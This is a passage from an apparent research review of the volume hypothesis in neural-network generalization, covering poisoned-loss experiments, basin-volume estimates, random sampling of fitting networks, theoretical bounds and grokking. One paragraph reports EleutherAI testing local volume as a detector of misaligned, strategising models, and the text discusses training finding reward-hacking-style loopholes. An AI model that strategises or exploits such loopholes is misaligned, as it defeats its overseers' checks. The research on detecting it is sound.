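Part of their argument for the volume hypothesis is close to circular. They define a minimum's basin of attraction as the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. They trained six times from each of four kinds of random starting weights, and every run found a good solution. It follows that the good basins cover nearly all of the starting distribution, but this only restates the result in terms of volume. The hypothesis explains something only if a separate measurement, made around the minima themselves, gives the same ranking. The Hessian results were a first attempt at such a measurement.

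### The poisoned loss

Huang and colleagues made the approach better known and measured volumes more directly. They took a training set $D_t$ and a separate poison set $D_p$ from the same distribution, and minimized

$$\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} -\log p_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} -\log\big[1-p_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is cross-entropy turned round, so it is low when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The poison factor $\beta$ is the share of each training batch that comes from the poison set. Raising it makes the network worse on new data while it goes on fitting the training set.

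Their simplest problem was the swiss roll, in which points of two classes lie along intertwined spirals in a plane. They trained a network normally, then minimized the poisoned loss starting from the network's state after every tenth pass through the data. Each run reached a nearby minimum with almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy. So bad minima were not rare or far away in this problem, and something other than distance kept ordinary training out of them.

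The larger test used Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a collection of photographed digits whose 531,000 extra images served as the poison set. Huang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with and without poison, from the same initial weights and with otherwise identical settings. Both versions got every training image right, but the ordinary one got 97.1% of the test images right and the poisoned one 28.2%.

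Each basin was measured by the distance from the minimum to the basin's edge along 3,000 random directions. Across a range of poison factors, classifiers with lower test accuracy had shorter distances. On SVHN, the basins around minima that generalized well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around minima that generalized poorly.

In a network with 269,722 parameters, the reported size of the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a radius only about 8% shorter is enough to produce that figure. The measurements show that poisoned basins are somewhat narrower, but the exact exponent deserves little trust because such estimates are fragile.

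### Why poisoned minima are sharper

Huang and colleagues explain the difference through margins. A small change to a network's weights moves the boundaries between its classes. The loss stays low if the training points lie far from these boundaries, but if a boundary passes close to many points, a small change is enough to misclassify some. A flat minimum is therefore the counterpart of a wide-margin linear classifier, which separates two classes with the largest possible gap.

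The swiss roll pictures fit this account. The ordinary network draws a smooth boundary midway between the spirals. The poisoned network has to classify training points correctly and their neighbours incorrectly, so it puts many training points on small islands of the correct class or at the tips of thin peninsulas. Almost any movement of the boundary puts such a point on the wrong side.

Two other results connect complicated boundaries with curvature. Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, found that the number of unusually large Hessian eigenvalues is proportional to the complexity of the boundary. For two-layer networks, Wu and colleagues proved an inequality:

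$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \;\le\; \|B\|^4 + \|I_c\|^2$$

The left side measures how steeply the output changes with the input. $B$ contains the first layer's weights, and $I_c$ is closely related to the curvature of the loss along the hidden units' biases. A function that varies steeply must therefore have large weights or high curvature. But a smooth function can also sit at a sharp point, so the inequality doesn't prove the conclusion Wu and colleagues draw from it, that simple solutions lie in flat regions.

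The margin account also implies that training can miss the intended solution. Huang and colleagues built a problem where the natural boundary is a circle between a ring of red points and a ring of blue ones, one inside the other. When the gap between the rings was wide, training consistently found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, so that the circle had to pass very close to every point on both rings, training instead found boundaries that isolated red points individually and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. The bias they describe is therefore towards wide margins, which coincide with the intended rule only when the data leave room around it. By the same reasoning, training should find a loophole if it separates the training data with a wider margin than the intended rule does.

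### Measuring how much behaviour survives

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with their local volume. They take a trained network $\theta$ as an anchor and define its neighbourhood as the parameter settings $\theta'$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_{\theta'}(x)\big)\Big] < \epsilon$$

and which a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the region. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and it is zero if they are identical. They usually set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. For a single two-class prediction of 90%, a shift to 85% is already slightly too much.

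Defining the neighbourhood this way requires no labels, and the divergence is always lowest at the anchor, even before training has finished, so they could follow the neighbourhood's volume through training. They measured that volume using a Gaussian as the starting distribution.

Their account of why random directions give too small a volume is easiest to follow for an ellipsoid with half-axes $R_1, \dots, R_n$. In a unit direction $u$, the distance $r$ to the surface satisfies

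$$\frac{1}{r^2} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction has a small component along nearly every axis, with each $u_i^2$ around $1/n$. So $1/r^2$ is close to the average of $1/R_i^2$, which the short axes dominate. But the true volume depends on the product of all the axis lengths, so the long axes contribute fully too.

Suppose 500 axes have length 1 and 500 have length 100. A typical random direction reaches the surface at a distance of about 1.41, which would imply a volume $10^{150}$ times that of the unit ball. The true ratio is $10^{1000}$.

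Scherlis and Belrose favour the flatter axes by multiplying each random direction $u$ by a matrix $P$ with determinant one. They then measure the distance along the resulting direction and divide the result by $\|Pu\|^n$ to correct for the uneven sampling. For a perfect ellipsoid, the ideal $P$ is proportional to $H^{-1/2}$, and every direction then gives the exact volume. They can also compare choices of $P$, because Markov's inequality limits the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude to at most one in $10^m$. A much larger estimate is therefore almost certainly better.

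Oddly, in their smallest network, which had 4,810 parameters, using the full Hessian hardly improved on plain random directions. The Hessian's diagonal did much better, as did the Adam optimizer's running statistics, which take almost no extra computation. They have no firm explanation for this. The choice of $P$ could also bias the comparison between networks, so they report estimates with and without $P$.

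The poisoning test used a 3.4-million-parameter version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without Huang and colleagues' poison term. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume by both estimates. But one exceptionally long direction determined the whole uncorrected estimate for the unpoisoned network, which shows how fragile that method is.

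For much of training, until around step 30,000, the poisoned network had a larger local volume than the ordinary one. Its volume then fell below the ordinary network's, at about the same time as its losses on the validation set and the poison set moved sharply apart. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison term at first just slowed learning. Local volume tends to fall as a network learns, so the poisoned network, having learned less, would have kept a larger volume.

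A large local volume is therefore not enough to show that a solution is good. An untrained network has a larger local volume than a trained one but is useless. Comparing volumes is meaningful only when the networks fit the training set about equally well, and comparing these two networks at step 20,000 would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Local volume has apparently worked less well for detecting hidden behaviour. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the method, tested it on misaligned models, reasoning that small weight changes might alter a model's behaviour more if the model is strategising. PulseAugur's *EleutherAI finds local volume measurement ineffective for detecting model misalignment*, a machine-written summary, reports that local volume was not competitive with an existing method that perturbs a network's internal activations instead of its weights.

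### Small doses of poison, and other optimizers

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used much less poisoned data than the extreme cases described so far. They trained fully connected networks on 6,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus varying numbers of mislabelled examples, and measured the basins along 500 random directions rescaled by filter normalization. The basins were already noticeably smaller when the mislabelled examples amounted to about 3% of the training set, or 150 to 180 images.

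They note one exception, on CIFAR-10 with small amounts of poison, where some combinations of starting weights and training images gave basins that were no smaller. They attribute this to numerical error and to the low test accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks. The second reason is plausible, since this kind of network reached only 52.8% even when they trained it on all of CIFAR-10, and a few wrong labels can't make an already poor clean solution much worse.

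Zhang and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' attack sets for the 2021 comparison of flatness and $P(f)$ described earlier. They reduced MNIST to two classes (digits 0–4 and 5–9) with 500 training images, and CIFAR-10 to cars and cats with 5,000. The attack set ranged from empty to as large as the training set. They measured sharpness when each network first reached zero training error, which avoids some of the problems caused by the network's growing confidence.

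In a small fully connected network, training with Adam or Entropy-SGD could break the link between sharpness and test accuracy, even though the test accuracies hardly changed. Adam weakened the link less in a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. The link between $P(f)$ and test accuracy held under both optimizers. $P(f)$ depends only on which labels the network gives, so the choice of optimizer can change it only by leading to a different function.

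This weakens the case for using sharpness at a single point to identify bad solutions. If switching from SGD to Adam can hide the difference in sharpness between a poisoned network and a clean one, that difference isn't a fixed property of the two functions. Basin volume may be more robust to the choice of optimizer. Fan and colleagues trained with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and the poisoned basins were still smaller in nearly every case.

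### Extra constraints or bad generalization

Unlike an ordinary network, a poisoned one must fit a second set of examples as well as the training set. Each added example rules out some parameter settings, so its basin might be small because of these extra constraints and not because the network generalizes badly.

Huang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both measured basins with the ordinary training loss, which removes the simplest form of this worry. A perturbed network could lose its wrong answers on the poison set and still count as inside the basin. Scherlis and Belrose's main measurement is more exposed to it because they used held-out images, on which the perturbed network had to keep the anchor's mistakes. But they repeated the measurement on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike, and the poisoned one still had a smaller volume.

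The extra examples could still matter indirectly, by pushing the network to a part of parameter space where basins are small. As a control for this, Fan and colleagues added correctly labelled examples, which also shrank the basins, but by less than the same number of mislabelled ones did.

That is good evidence that the labels matter and not just their number, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Suppose a network already classifies 95% of new digits correctly. Given 180 new examples, it has to change its answer on about 9 if the labels are correct and on nearly all 180 if they are wrong. The mislabelled examples constrain the network much more because they contradict the rule it would otherwise have learned. Basins may shrink according to how many exceptions a network has to store, and bad generalization may be another result of storing them.

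A more direct test is to find a bad minimum without any poison in the loss. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained a network on several altered copies of each training image, all with random labels. They then switched to the original images with their true labels and trained with plain SGD. An 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy but 56.0% test accuracy, compared with 84.8% when training started from an ordinary random initialization.

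SGD had changed the memorizing network just enough to fit the true labels. Its weights moved about 0.2 times the size of the final weights in the second stage, compared with about 0.95 times when training from a random start. The resulting network had larger weights than an ordinarily trained one and was easier to fool with small changes to the images, which suggests narrow margins. Liu and colleagues didn't measure its sharpness.

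Standard training techniques recovered most of the lost test accuracy. From the bad start, accuracy rose to 89.4% with data augmentation (random crops and flips), to 83.2% with a penalty on large weights, and to 89.0% with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. With all three, the network reached 95.3% from either start.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) made the missing measurement in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. They used the same two-stage method to prepare an 18-layer network with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain SGD would stay at such a point, because both the gradient and its noise vanish at zero loss. To keep the parameters moving, they randomly flipped labels with probability 0.2, drawing new flips at each step.

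They had proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, this kind of training approaches a stationary point of

$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the label noise and $B$ the batch size. $R$ is a penalty on sharpness, and for small steps it is close to a quarter of the Hessian's trace. In the experiment the network left the bad minimum and moved to flatter ones. Its test accuracy rose to within 1% of ordinary SGD's, closely following the fall in the trace.

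This seems to be the best available answer to the objection. The bad minimum was sharper than the good ones on the same landscape, even though the loss no longer rewarded wrong answers. The answer is incomplete because the network had reached that minimum by memorizing random labels and probably still carried traces of them.

The two-stage experiments also show a limit to the protection that volume offers. The volume hypothesis is about networks that start from random weights. If a network starts near a bad solution that fits the new training data with almost no change, plain SGD can stay near that solution, however little volume it has.

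### From poisoned networks to loopholes

Comparing individual basins doesn't show how much volume bad solutions occupy in total. There are $9^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{9{,}542}$, ways to give each of 10,000 ten-class images a wrong label. If each had its own basin, a disadvantage of 10,000 orders of magnitude per basin would shrink to about 458 in the sum. Fan and colleagues note more generally that many small minima can together occupy more volume than one large one. Estimating the total requires sampling across parameter space, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) do for binary networks in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

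Volume is also only part of what determines where training ends. Scherlis and Belrose write the odds of ending in a region $A$ rather than a region $B$ as

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}$$

where $\mu_0$ is a region's share of the starting distribution and $\bar f$ is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability density there. They conjecture that the first term is the larger one if both regions have low training loss. The poisoning experiments bear only on the first term.

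There is a simple reason why functions that fail on new data must have little volume in total. A function that is wrong on half of all new examples has a chance of $(1/2)^{5{,}000}$, or about $10^{-1{,}505}$, of getting 5,000 random training examples right. Averaged over possible training sets, all such functions that survive can therefore fill at most $10^{-1{,}505}$ of the starting distribution. Zhang and colleagues use a related bound for a single function $f$ that fits $m$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error $\varepsilon(f)$ satisfies

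$$\varepsilon(f) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}$$

Neither argument uses any property of neural networks. Networks matter because, if the volume hypothesis is right, they give the good functions much more volume than this.

The bound's error term counts wrong labels on new data from the training distribution. A loophole that gives the right label everywhere in that distribution has zero error, so the bound sets no limit on its volume.

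The margin account doesn't obviously apply either. Poisoned networks are complicated by design, because they must treat training images differently from other images of the same kind. Specifying which 512 of the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set Wu and colleagues trained on takes about 4,250 bits, if no description is shorter than a list. By the description-length argument, that alone would reduce the volume by around 1,280 orders of magnitude. A network that detects a watermark, or an agent that always goes right, doesn't need such a list.

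## Training sets of different sizes, and sampling networks without gradient descent

Poisoned networks generalize worse than anything ordinary training is likely to produce. Another test compares an ordinary network with a better one. A network trained on 60 MNIST images and a network trained on all 60,000 both fit those 60, so both are minima of the loss on them. If flatter minima generalize better, the network trained on all 60,000 should sit in the wider basin.

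### Better networks in smaller basins

Fan and colleagues found larger basins in networks that generalized worse. They trained small fully connected networks on subsets of MNIST ranging from 60 images to the full 60,000, and did the same with CIFAR-10. They then measured every network's basin using the loss on the small subset, with 500 random directions and a loss cutoff of 0.1, and averaged over ten combinations of starting weights and data. Networks trained on 60 MNIST images had larger basins than those trained on the full set, but their test accuracy was 67.5%, against 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 50 images also had larger basins, with 19.7% test accuracy against 52.8% for the full set.

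Volume estimates are fragile, but this result doesn't depend on one unusual direction. Random perturbations moved the low-data networks further before reaching the cutoff than any perturbation moved the full-data networks. The order was also the same for other cutoffs and for most ways of summarizing the distances, including taking the shortest.

The margin account from the previous section may explain this. With 60 training images, there is a lot of empty space between the classes, so the boundary can stay far from every image. A network trained on 60,000 images has to fit its boundary around many unusual digits, so the boundary may pass closer to some of the original 60.

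The description-length argument doesn't really predict that the better network should be flatter here either, because it favours the shortest combined description of the model and the data at hand. Encoding how people write odd-looking sevens takes extra bits, and if none of the 60 images is an odd-looking seven, those bits don't shorten the description of the data. So the original reasoning still holds, but the claim that flatter minima generalize better fails, at least when the networks have seen different amounts of data.

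The link between larger basins and better test accuracy holds better when the training set stays the same. Fan and colleagues trained on fixed MNIST subsets with different batch sizes, and smaller batches gave larger basins and better test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. SAM also gave larger basins and modest gains in accuracy. When only the random starting weights changed, the relation between volume and accuracy was noisy. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on what the experimenter varies.

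This result fits poorly with the idea that memorizing solutions are sharp, because the network in the flattest basin was trained on very little data, and people often describe such networks as having memorized their data. That description is only partly right, since the network's 67.5% accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The network has learned a crude rule, and solutions of that kind can be very flat.

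The experiment's results fit the volume hypothesis better. It predicts that training on 60 images will end in the largest basin on the 60-image landscape, which belongs to a network that generalizes poorly. With more images, that network no longer fits the training set, so its basin disappears from the new landscape, and training finds the largest basin among those that remain. Fan and colleagues saw this at every training-set size they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 60-image landscape also contains networks that generalize well, but their basins occupy too little of it for training to find them.

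### How fast basins shrink

Fan and colleagues also measured each network's basin on its own training set. On the image datasets, the longest distance $r_{\max}$ among the random directions followed a power law in the number of training examples $D$:

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

For the standard MNIST network, $\alpha$ was −0.1835, so a thousandfold increase in data multiplies the basin's radius by $1000^{-0.1835} \approx 0.28$. The network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and 235,146 parameters in total. If volume scales as $r_{\max}$ to the power of the number of parameters, as Fan and colleagues assume, the basin's volume shrinks by about 129,000 orders of magnitude.

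| Dataset and network | $\alpha$ | Radius left after 1,000 times more data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | With all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.1835 | 28% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected, SAM | −0.1485 | 36% | 67.8% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.0853 | 55% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.3394 | 10% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.2339 | 20% | 23.0% | 75.5% |
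| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), fully connected | −0.3747 | 8% | 63.9% | 88.2% |

Basins shrink less in set-ups that generalize better. Convolutional networks, whose design suits images, have smaller exponents than fully connected ones on the same data. Fan and colleagues suggest that in a well-suited network, even a small training set produces a landscape similar to that of the whole distribution, so adding data changes it less.

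Measurement choices can change the exponent $\alpha$ as much as a change of architecture does. For the standard MNIST network, lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed $\alpha$ from −0.1835 to −0.2647. Leaving out filter normalization changed it to −0.0863, which is almost exactly the value for the convolutional network. The trend remained downward in every case.

Adding 180 correctly labelled images to 6,000 is a 3% increase. With $\alpha = -0.1835$, this should reduce the basin's radius by about 0.5% and its volume by some 550 orders of magnitude. Poisoning the set with 180 mislabelled images shrinks the basin more, presumably because each one needs its own exception. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that the loss landscape of a small training set has many sharp minima that generalize badly and a few that generalize very well. If so, an algorithm can't find the good ones just by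 looking for sharpness.

The pattern does not hold on the swiss roll. With enough training points, the network that training finds has a *smaller* basin than networks trained on more points, and there is no power law. These differences are small, about the size of the variation between random starts, and the choice of cutoff can change which basin looks larger. Modular arithmetic, covered in the next section, is another exception.

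Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the small basins may be so numerous that their combined volume exceeds that of the large ones. The swiss roll network has around 4,400 parameters, so a basin with a 1% shorter radius has about 19 orders of magnitude less volume, and it would take more than $10^{19}$ of them to outweigh each large one. This may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because it fits whether or not training finds the largest basin. Any smaller basin that training finds can be explained by an uncounted number of others. Settling the matter requires measuring the total volume.

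### Guessing weights until they fit

The most direct way to sample networks by volume is to guess their weights. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew every weight of a network at random from between −1 and 1 and kept the network only if it classified every training example correctly. This "guess and check" procedure gives a fair sample of all the weight settings in that range that fit the training data, without using gradients.

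The method requires so much computation that it is practical only for tiny problems. A random labelling of 32 examples from two classes has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being entirely correct. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was a LeNet, an early convolutional design, with more than 10,000 parameters, enough to fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. The guessed networks nevertheless generalized about as well as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that when data are scarce, the volume of good solutions is enough for generalization without help from the optimizer.

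That comparison covers only guessed and trained networks within the same narrow band of normalized loss. They normalized the loss by rescaling each layer to a standard size, since larger weights alone can lower it. They acknowledged in a talk about the work that SGD would do much better without the bands, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. This is a large concession because the volume hypothesis is about where a typical fitting network lies, and the typical guess is in the high-loss bands.

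Chiang and colleagues also tried two gradient-free searches on larger training sets. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes near the best network so far. The networks they found generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. But both searches move step by step and may themselves be biased toward certain solutions, and Chiang and colleagues agreed that the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

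Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guessing experiment and traced the near-tie to SGD's starting weights. Rescaling a layer in a ReLU network without bias terms never changes which class wins, so guess and check gives the same accuracy whether the weights come from between −1 and 1 or between −0.2 and 0.2. But the range affects SGD. With five layers, the wider range makes every output $5^5 = 3{,}125$ times larger, so a margin of 0.01 becomes about 31. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then practically zero, even though the decision boundary is just as close to the example, and training stops almost as soon as the network classifies everything correctly.

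Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks trained with SGD and 2,000 found by guessing, all of which fitted 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3% and guessing stayed at 82.8%. When they continued training networks found by guessing with SGD, test accuracy rose in almost every case, even though these networks already fitted the training data perfectly.

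On this problem, SGD finds a part of the fitting region that generalizes unusually well and that random guesses seldom hit. Volume still explains much of the generalization, since a random network that happens to fit 16 images gets about 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. The optimizer accounts for the further rise to 96%, which cuts the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%.

Volume may also favour undesirable solutions. Chiang and colleagues raised, as a question for future work, whether image classifiers are easy to fool with tiny changes to a picture because fragile decision boundaries occupy more volume than robust ones.

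### Measuring the whole distribution

Methods from physics can handle larger training sets. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of the volume of all states with a given property, and physicists have algorithms for estimating it when the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used this approach on a small network that classified points on spirals. Badly overfitted solutions existed, but their entropy was so low that training was unlikely to find them.

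Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used molecular simulation techniques on four tasks. At low training loss, the test performance that occupied the largest volume of parameter space generally matched or beat that of a well-tuned SGD run. The advantage was smaller in wider networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD generalized far better than a random fit.

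Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments used very different amounts of data and set out to cover the range between them. They worked with networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so $N$ weights give $2^N$ possible networks, and volume can be measured by counting networks. They wanted to find $g(A,Q)$, the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. With $N$ between 75,958 and 151,862, there are too many networks to list.

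The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates the counts with a random walk. It starts with the guess that $g$ is the same everywhere. At each step it flips a few weights, typically three to nine here, computes the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$, and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

It then multiplies the estimate of $g$ for the walk's current combination by a factor above one. This makes the walk less likely to return to combinations it has visited often, and pushes it towards rare ones. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally, the algorithm replaces the factor by its square root and restarts the count of visits. By the time the factor is very close to one, the values of $g$ have settled at the right proportions. The largest of these runs took 645 hours.

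Among the networks with perfect training accuracy, the counts fall off steeply on either side of a peak. The test accuracy at the peak is what one would almost certainly get by drawing a fitting network at random. Pakman and colleagues compared it with gradient training of the same binary networks. For their basic architecture, using the whole training set in each gradient step, the accuracies were:

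| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap fell from about 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. A deeper and a wider architecture also had smaller gaps at 600 images than at 30. With more data, test accuracy also varied less among the fitting networks. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's biases matter most when data are scarce and that volume becomes the main factor as data accumulate.

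The results support a weaker version of that conclusion. Most of the decline in the gap happens between 30 and 300 images. With small-batch SGD, the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of dataset and architecture, though the runs varied by several points. Both accuracies are also approaching 100%, which shrinks any gap measured in percentage points. On MNIST, the basic network drawn at random makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as the one trained by gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The random networks are therefore catching up on Fashion-MNIST, but on MNIST the answer depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio of mistakes.

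Pakman and colleagues are cautious about how closely binary networks of this size resemble ordinary ones. They also have a more basic objection to volume as an explanation: whether a network generalizes well depends on the right answers for new data, which the training set doesn't determine. Saying that "good" solutions have large volume is therefore either ill-defined or close to restating that training works. They would start instead from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions. It would follow that good solutions have large volume when the right answer is simple. This explanation is easier to apply to loopholes, because one can ask whether a loophole is simple without first deciding that it is bad.

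### Wide networks, deep networks and proofs

Increasing network size has no consistent effect on how well randomly sampled networks that fit the training data perform. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra width had little effect on the accuracy of sampled networks but improved networks trained with SGD, and extra depth made sampled networks worse. Pakman and colleagues found that wider sampled networks did slightly better in nearly every case and that depth had mixed effects.

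In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a problem simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a limited set of measurements, and the "network" is a product of weight matrices, possibly with a nonlinear function between them. The width is the size of the inner matrices, and the depth is the number of matrices. They proved that as the width grows, guess and check falls to the level of chance, so fitting the measurements doesn't help recover the rest of the matrix. They also proved that guess and check becomes nearly perfect as the depth grows. Their small experiments agree with both theorems.

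For example, suppose the unknown matrix is two-by-two, with 2 and 4 in the top row, 3 at the bottom left, and the bottom right entry missing. In a very wide product of random matrices, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Keeping only the draws that match the three known numbers leaves the fourth as random as before. In a very deep product, one direction grows so much faster than the others that the result is close to rank one, meaning that the rows are nearly multiples of each other. The bottom row must then be about 1.5 times the top row, so the missing entry is close to 6.

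That is the right answer if the unknown matrix has rank one. If the true entry were 10, the matrix would have rank two, and guessing in a deep network would still give something close to 6. The volume here favours the simplest matrix that fits, whether or not it is the true one.

The newest theoretical result is more favourable to volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a rectified network with $D$ layers of width $W$ and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings within a bounded box that fit $n$ training examples. They assume that a smaller network, with $d$ layers of width $w$, would reproduce the true function closely. They prove that with high probability the random large network errs on a share of new examples no greater than about

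$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to logarithms and constants. A large network of this kind has roughly $W^2D$ weights, so when $w$ and $d$ are small the bound grows much more slowly than the number of parameters.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one. In each layer, $w$ units copy the small network's computation, and strongly negative biases keep all the other units at zero. The weights on connections out of a unit that stays at zero have no effect, so they can take any value. For example, a large network with five inner layers of width 1,000 has about 5 million weights and biases. If the small network has width 5, only the biases and the weights on connections out of the five active units in each layer need to stay within limits. That is 6,000 numbers per layer, or 30,000 in all, which is less than 1% of the total.

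Suppose each of those 30,000 numbers can vary over only a thousandth of its full range. The copies of the small network then fill at least $10^{-90{,}000}$ of the box. A network that is wrong on 10% of new examples has a chance of $0.9^n$ of fitting $n$ random training examples, which drops below $10^{-90{,}000}$ at about 2 million examples. Beyond that, among the networks that fit, good ones fill more of the box than bad ones. Two million is fewer than the number of parameters in the network, but it is a lot of examples for a function that five units per layer can compute.

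Madhow and Wang also allow $m$ of the training labels to be wrong. They add a narrow spike to the small network for each wrong label, so that it fits those examples and hardly changes elsewhere. The bound becomes about $W(wD+m)d/n$. Each exception restricts something like another $W$ weights, which in the example above reduces the volume by around 3,000 orders of magnitude. This supports the suspicion that poisoned basins are small because those networks have to store exceptions. However, the guarantee is weak when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because the bound then levels off at about $W$ times that share. For a width of 1,000, it is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

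Madhow and Wang's bound is consistent with the failure of guessing in wide matrix factorizations. The bound rises with $W$, so for a fixed training set it eventually exceeds one and guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang also concede that drawing uniformly from all networks that fit the training data is an unrealistic way to learn. They chose it to separate the architecture's effect from the optimizer's.

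Their bound applies to every small network that reproduces the labels, and it is tightest for the smallest. In the example, a loophole that needs three units per layer instead of five restricts 10,000 fewer weights, which raises the guaranteed volume by 30,000 orders of magnitude. These are lower limits, so they don't prove that the loophole's total volume is larger. But the argument that favors a simple rule over memorized exceptions would give an even stronger guarantee for a still simpler loophole, provided that the loophole predicts the labels throughout the training distribution.

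## Modular arithmetic, where one network memorizes first and generalizes later

Addition modulo 97 works like addition on a clock with 97 hours: 60 + 50 = 110, which wraps round to 13. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers, so researchers can train a network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks of this kind. It soon got nearly every training pair right, while its test accuracy stayed very low. After far more training, test accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

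Grokking allows a cleaner comparison than the earlier experiments, which had to change the labels, add poisoned data or vary the amount of data. A single run on one training set reaches a memorizing solution and then a generalizing one, both with close to zero training loss. If memorizing solutions are sharper, the loss landscape around the network should flatten as it groks.

### What the two solutions compute

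*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses networks with one hidden layer. Early in training, the hidden weights hardly move from their random starting values, so the features they produce are still random. The output layer learns much faster and combines these features to fit the training pairs. Because the features are unrelated to addition, the combination doesn't work on new pairs.

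Later, each hidden unit learns a wave of a single frequency $k$. If a unit adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ and squares the result, it produces the product of the two waves, and

$$2\cos(\omega k a)\cos(\omega k b) = \cos\big(\omega k(a+b)\big) + \cos\big(\omega k(a-b)\big), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{97}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the sum $a+b$, and it has the same value for sums that are equal modulo 97 because the wave repeats every 97 steps. Units with shifted waves can cancel the other terms, which leaves a method that works for every pair.

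Tian's analysis also gives a reason why weight decay matters. Once the output layer fits the training pairs exactly, no error remains to train the hidden units. Weight decay keeps the output layer slightly short of an exact fit, and the hidden units learn their waves from the leftover error, which is roughly proportional to the strength of the decay. In a test on addition modulo 71 with 2,048 hidden units, the network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it.

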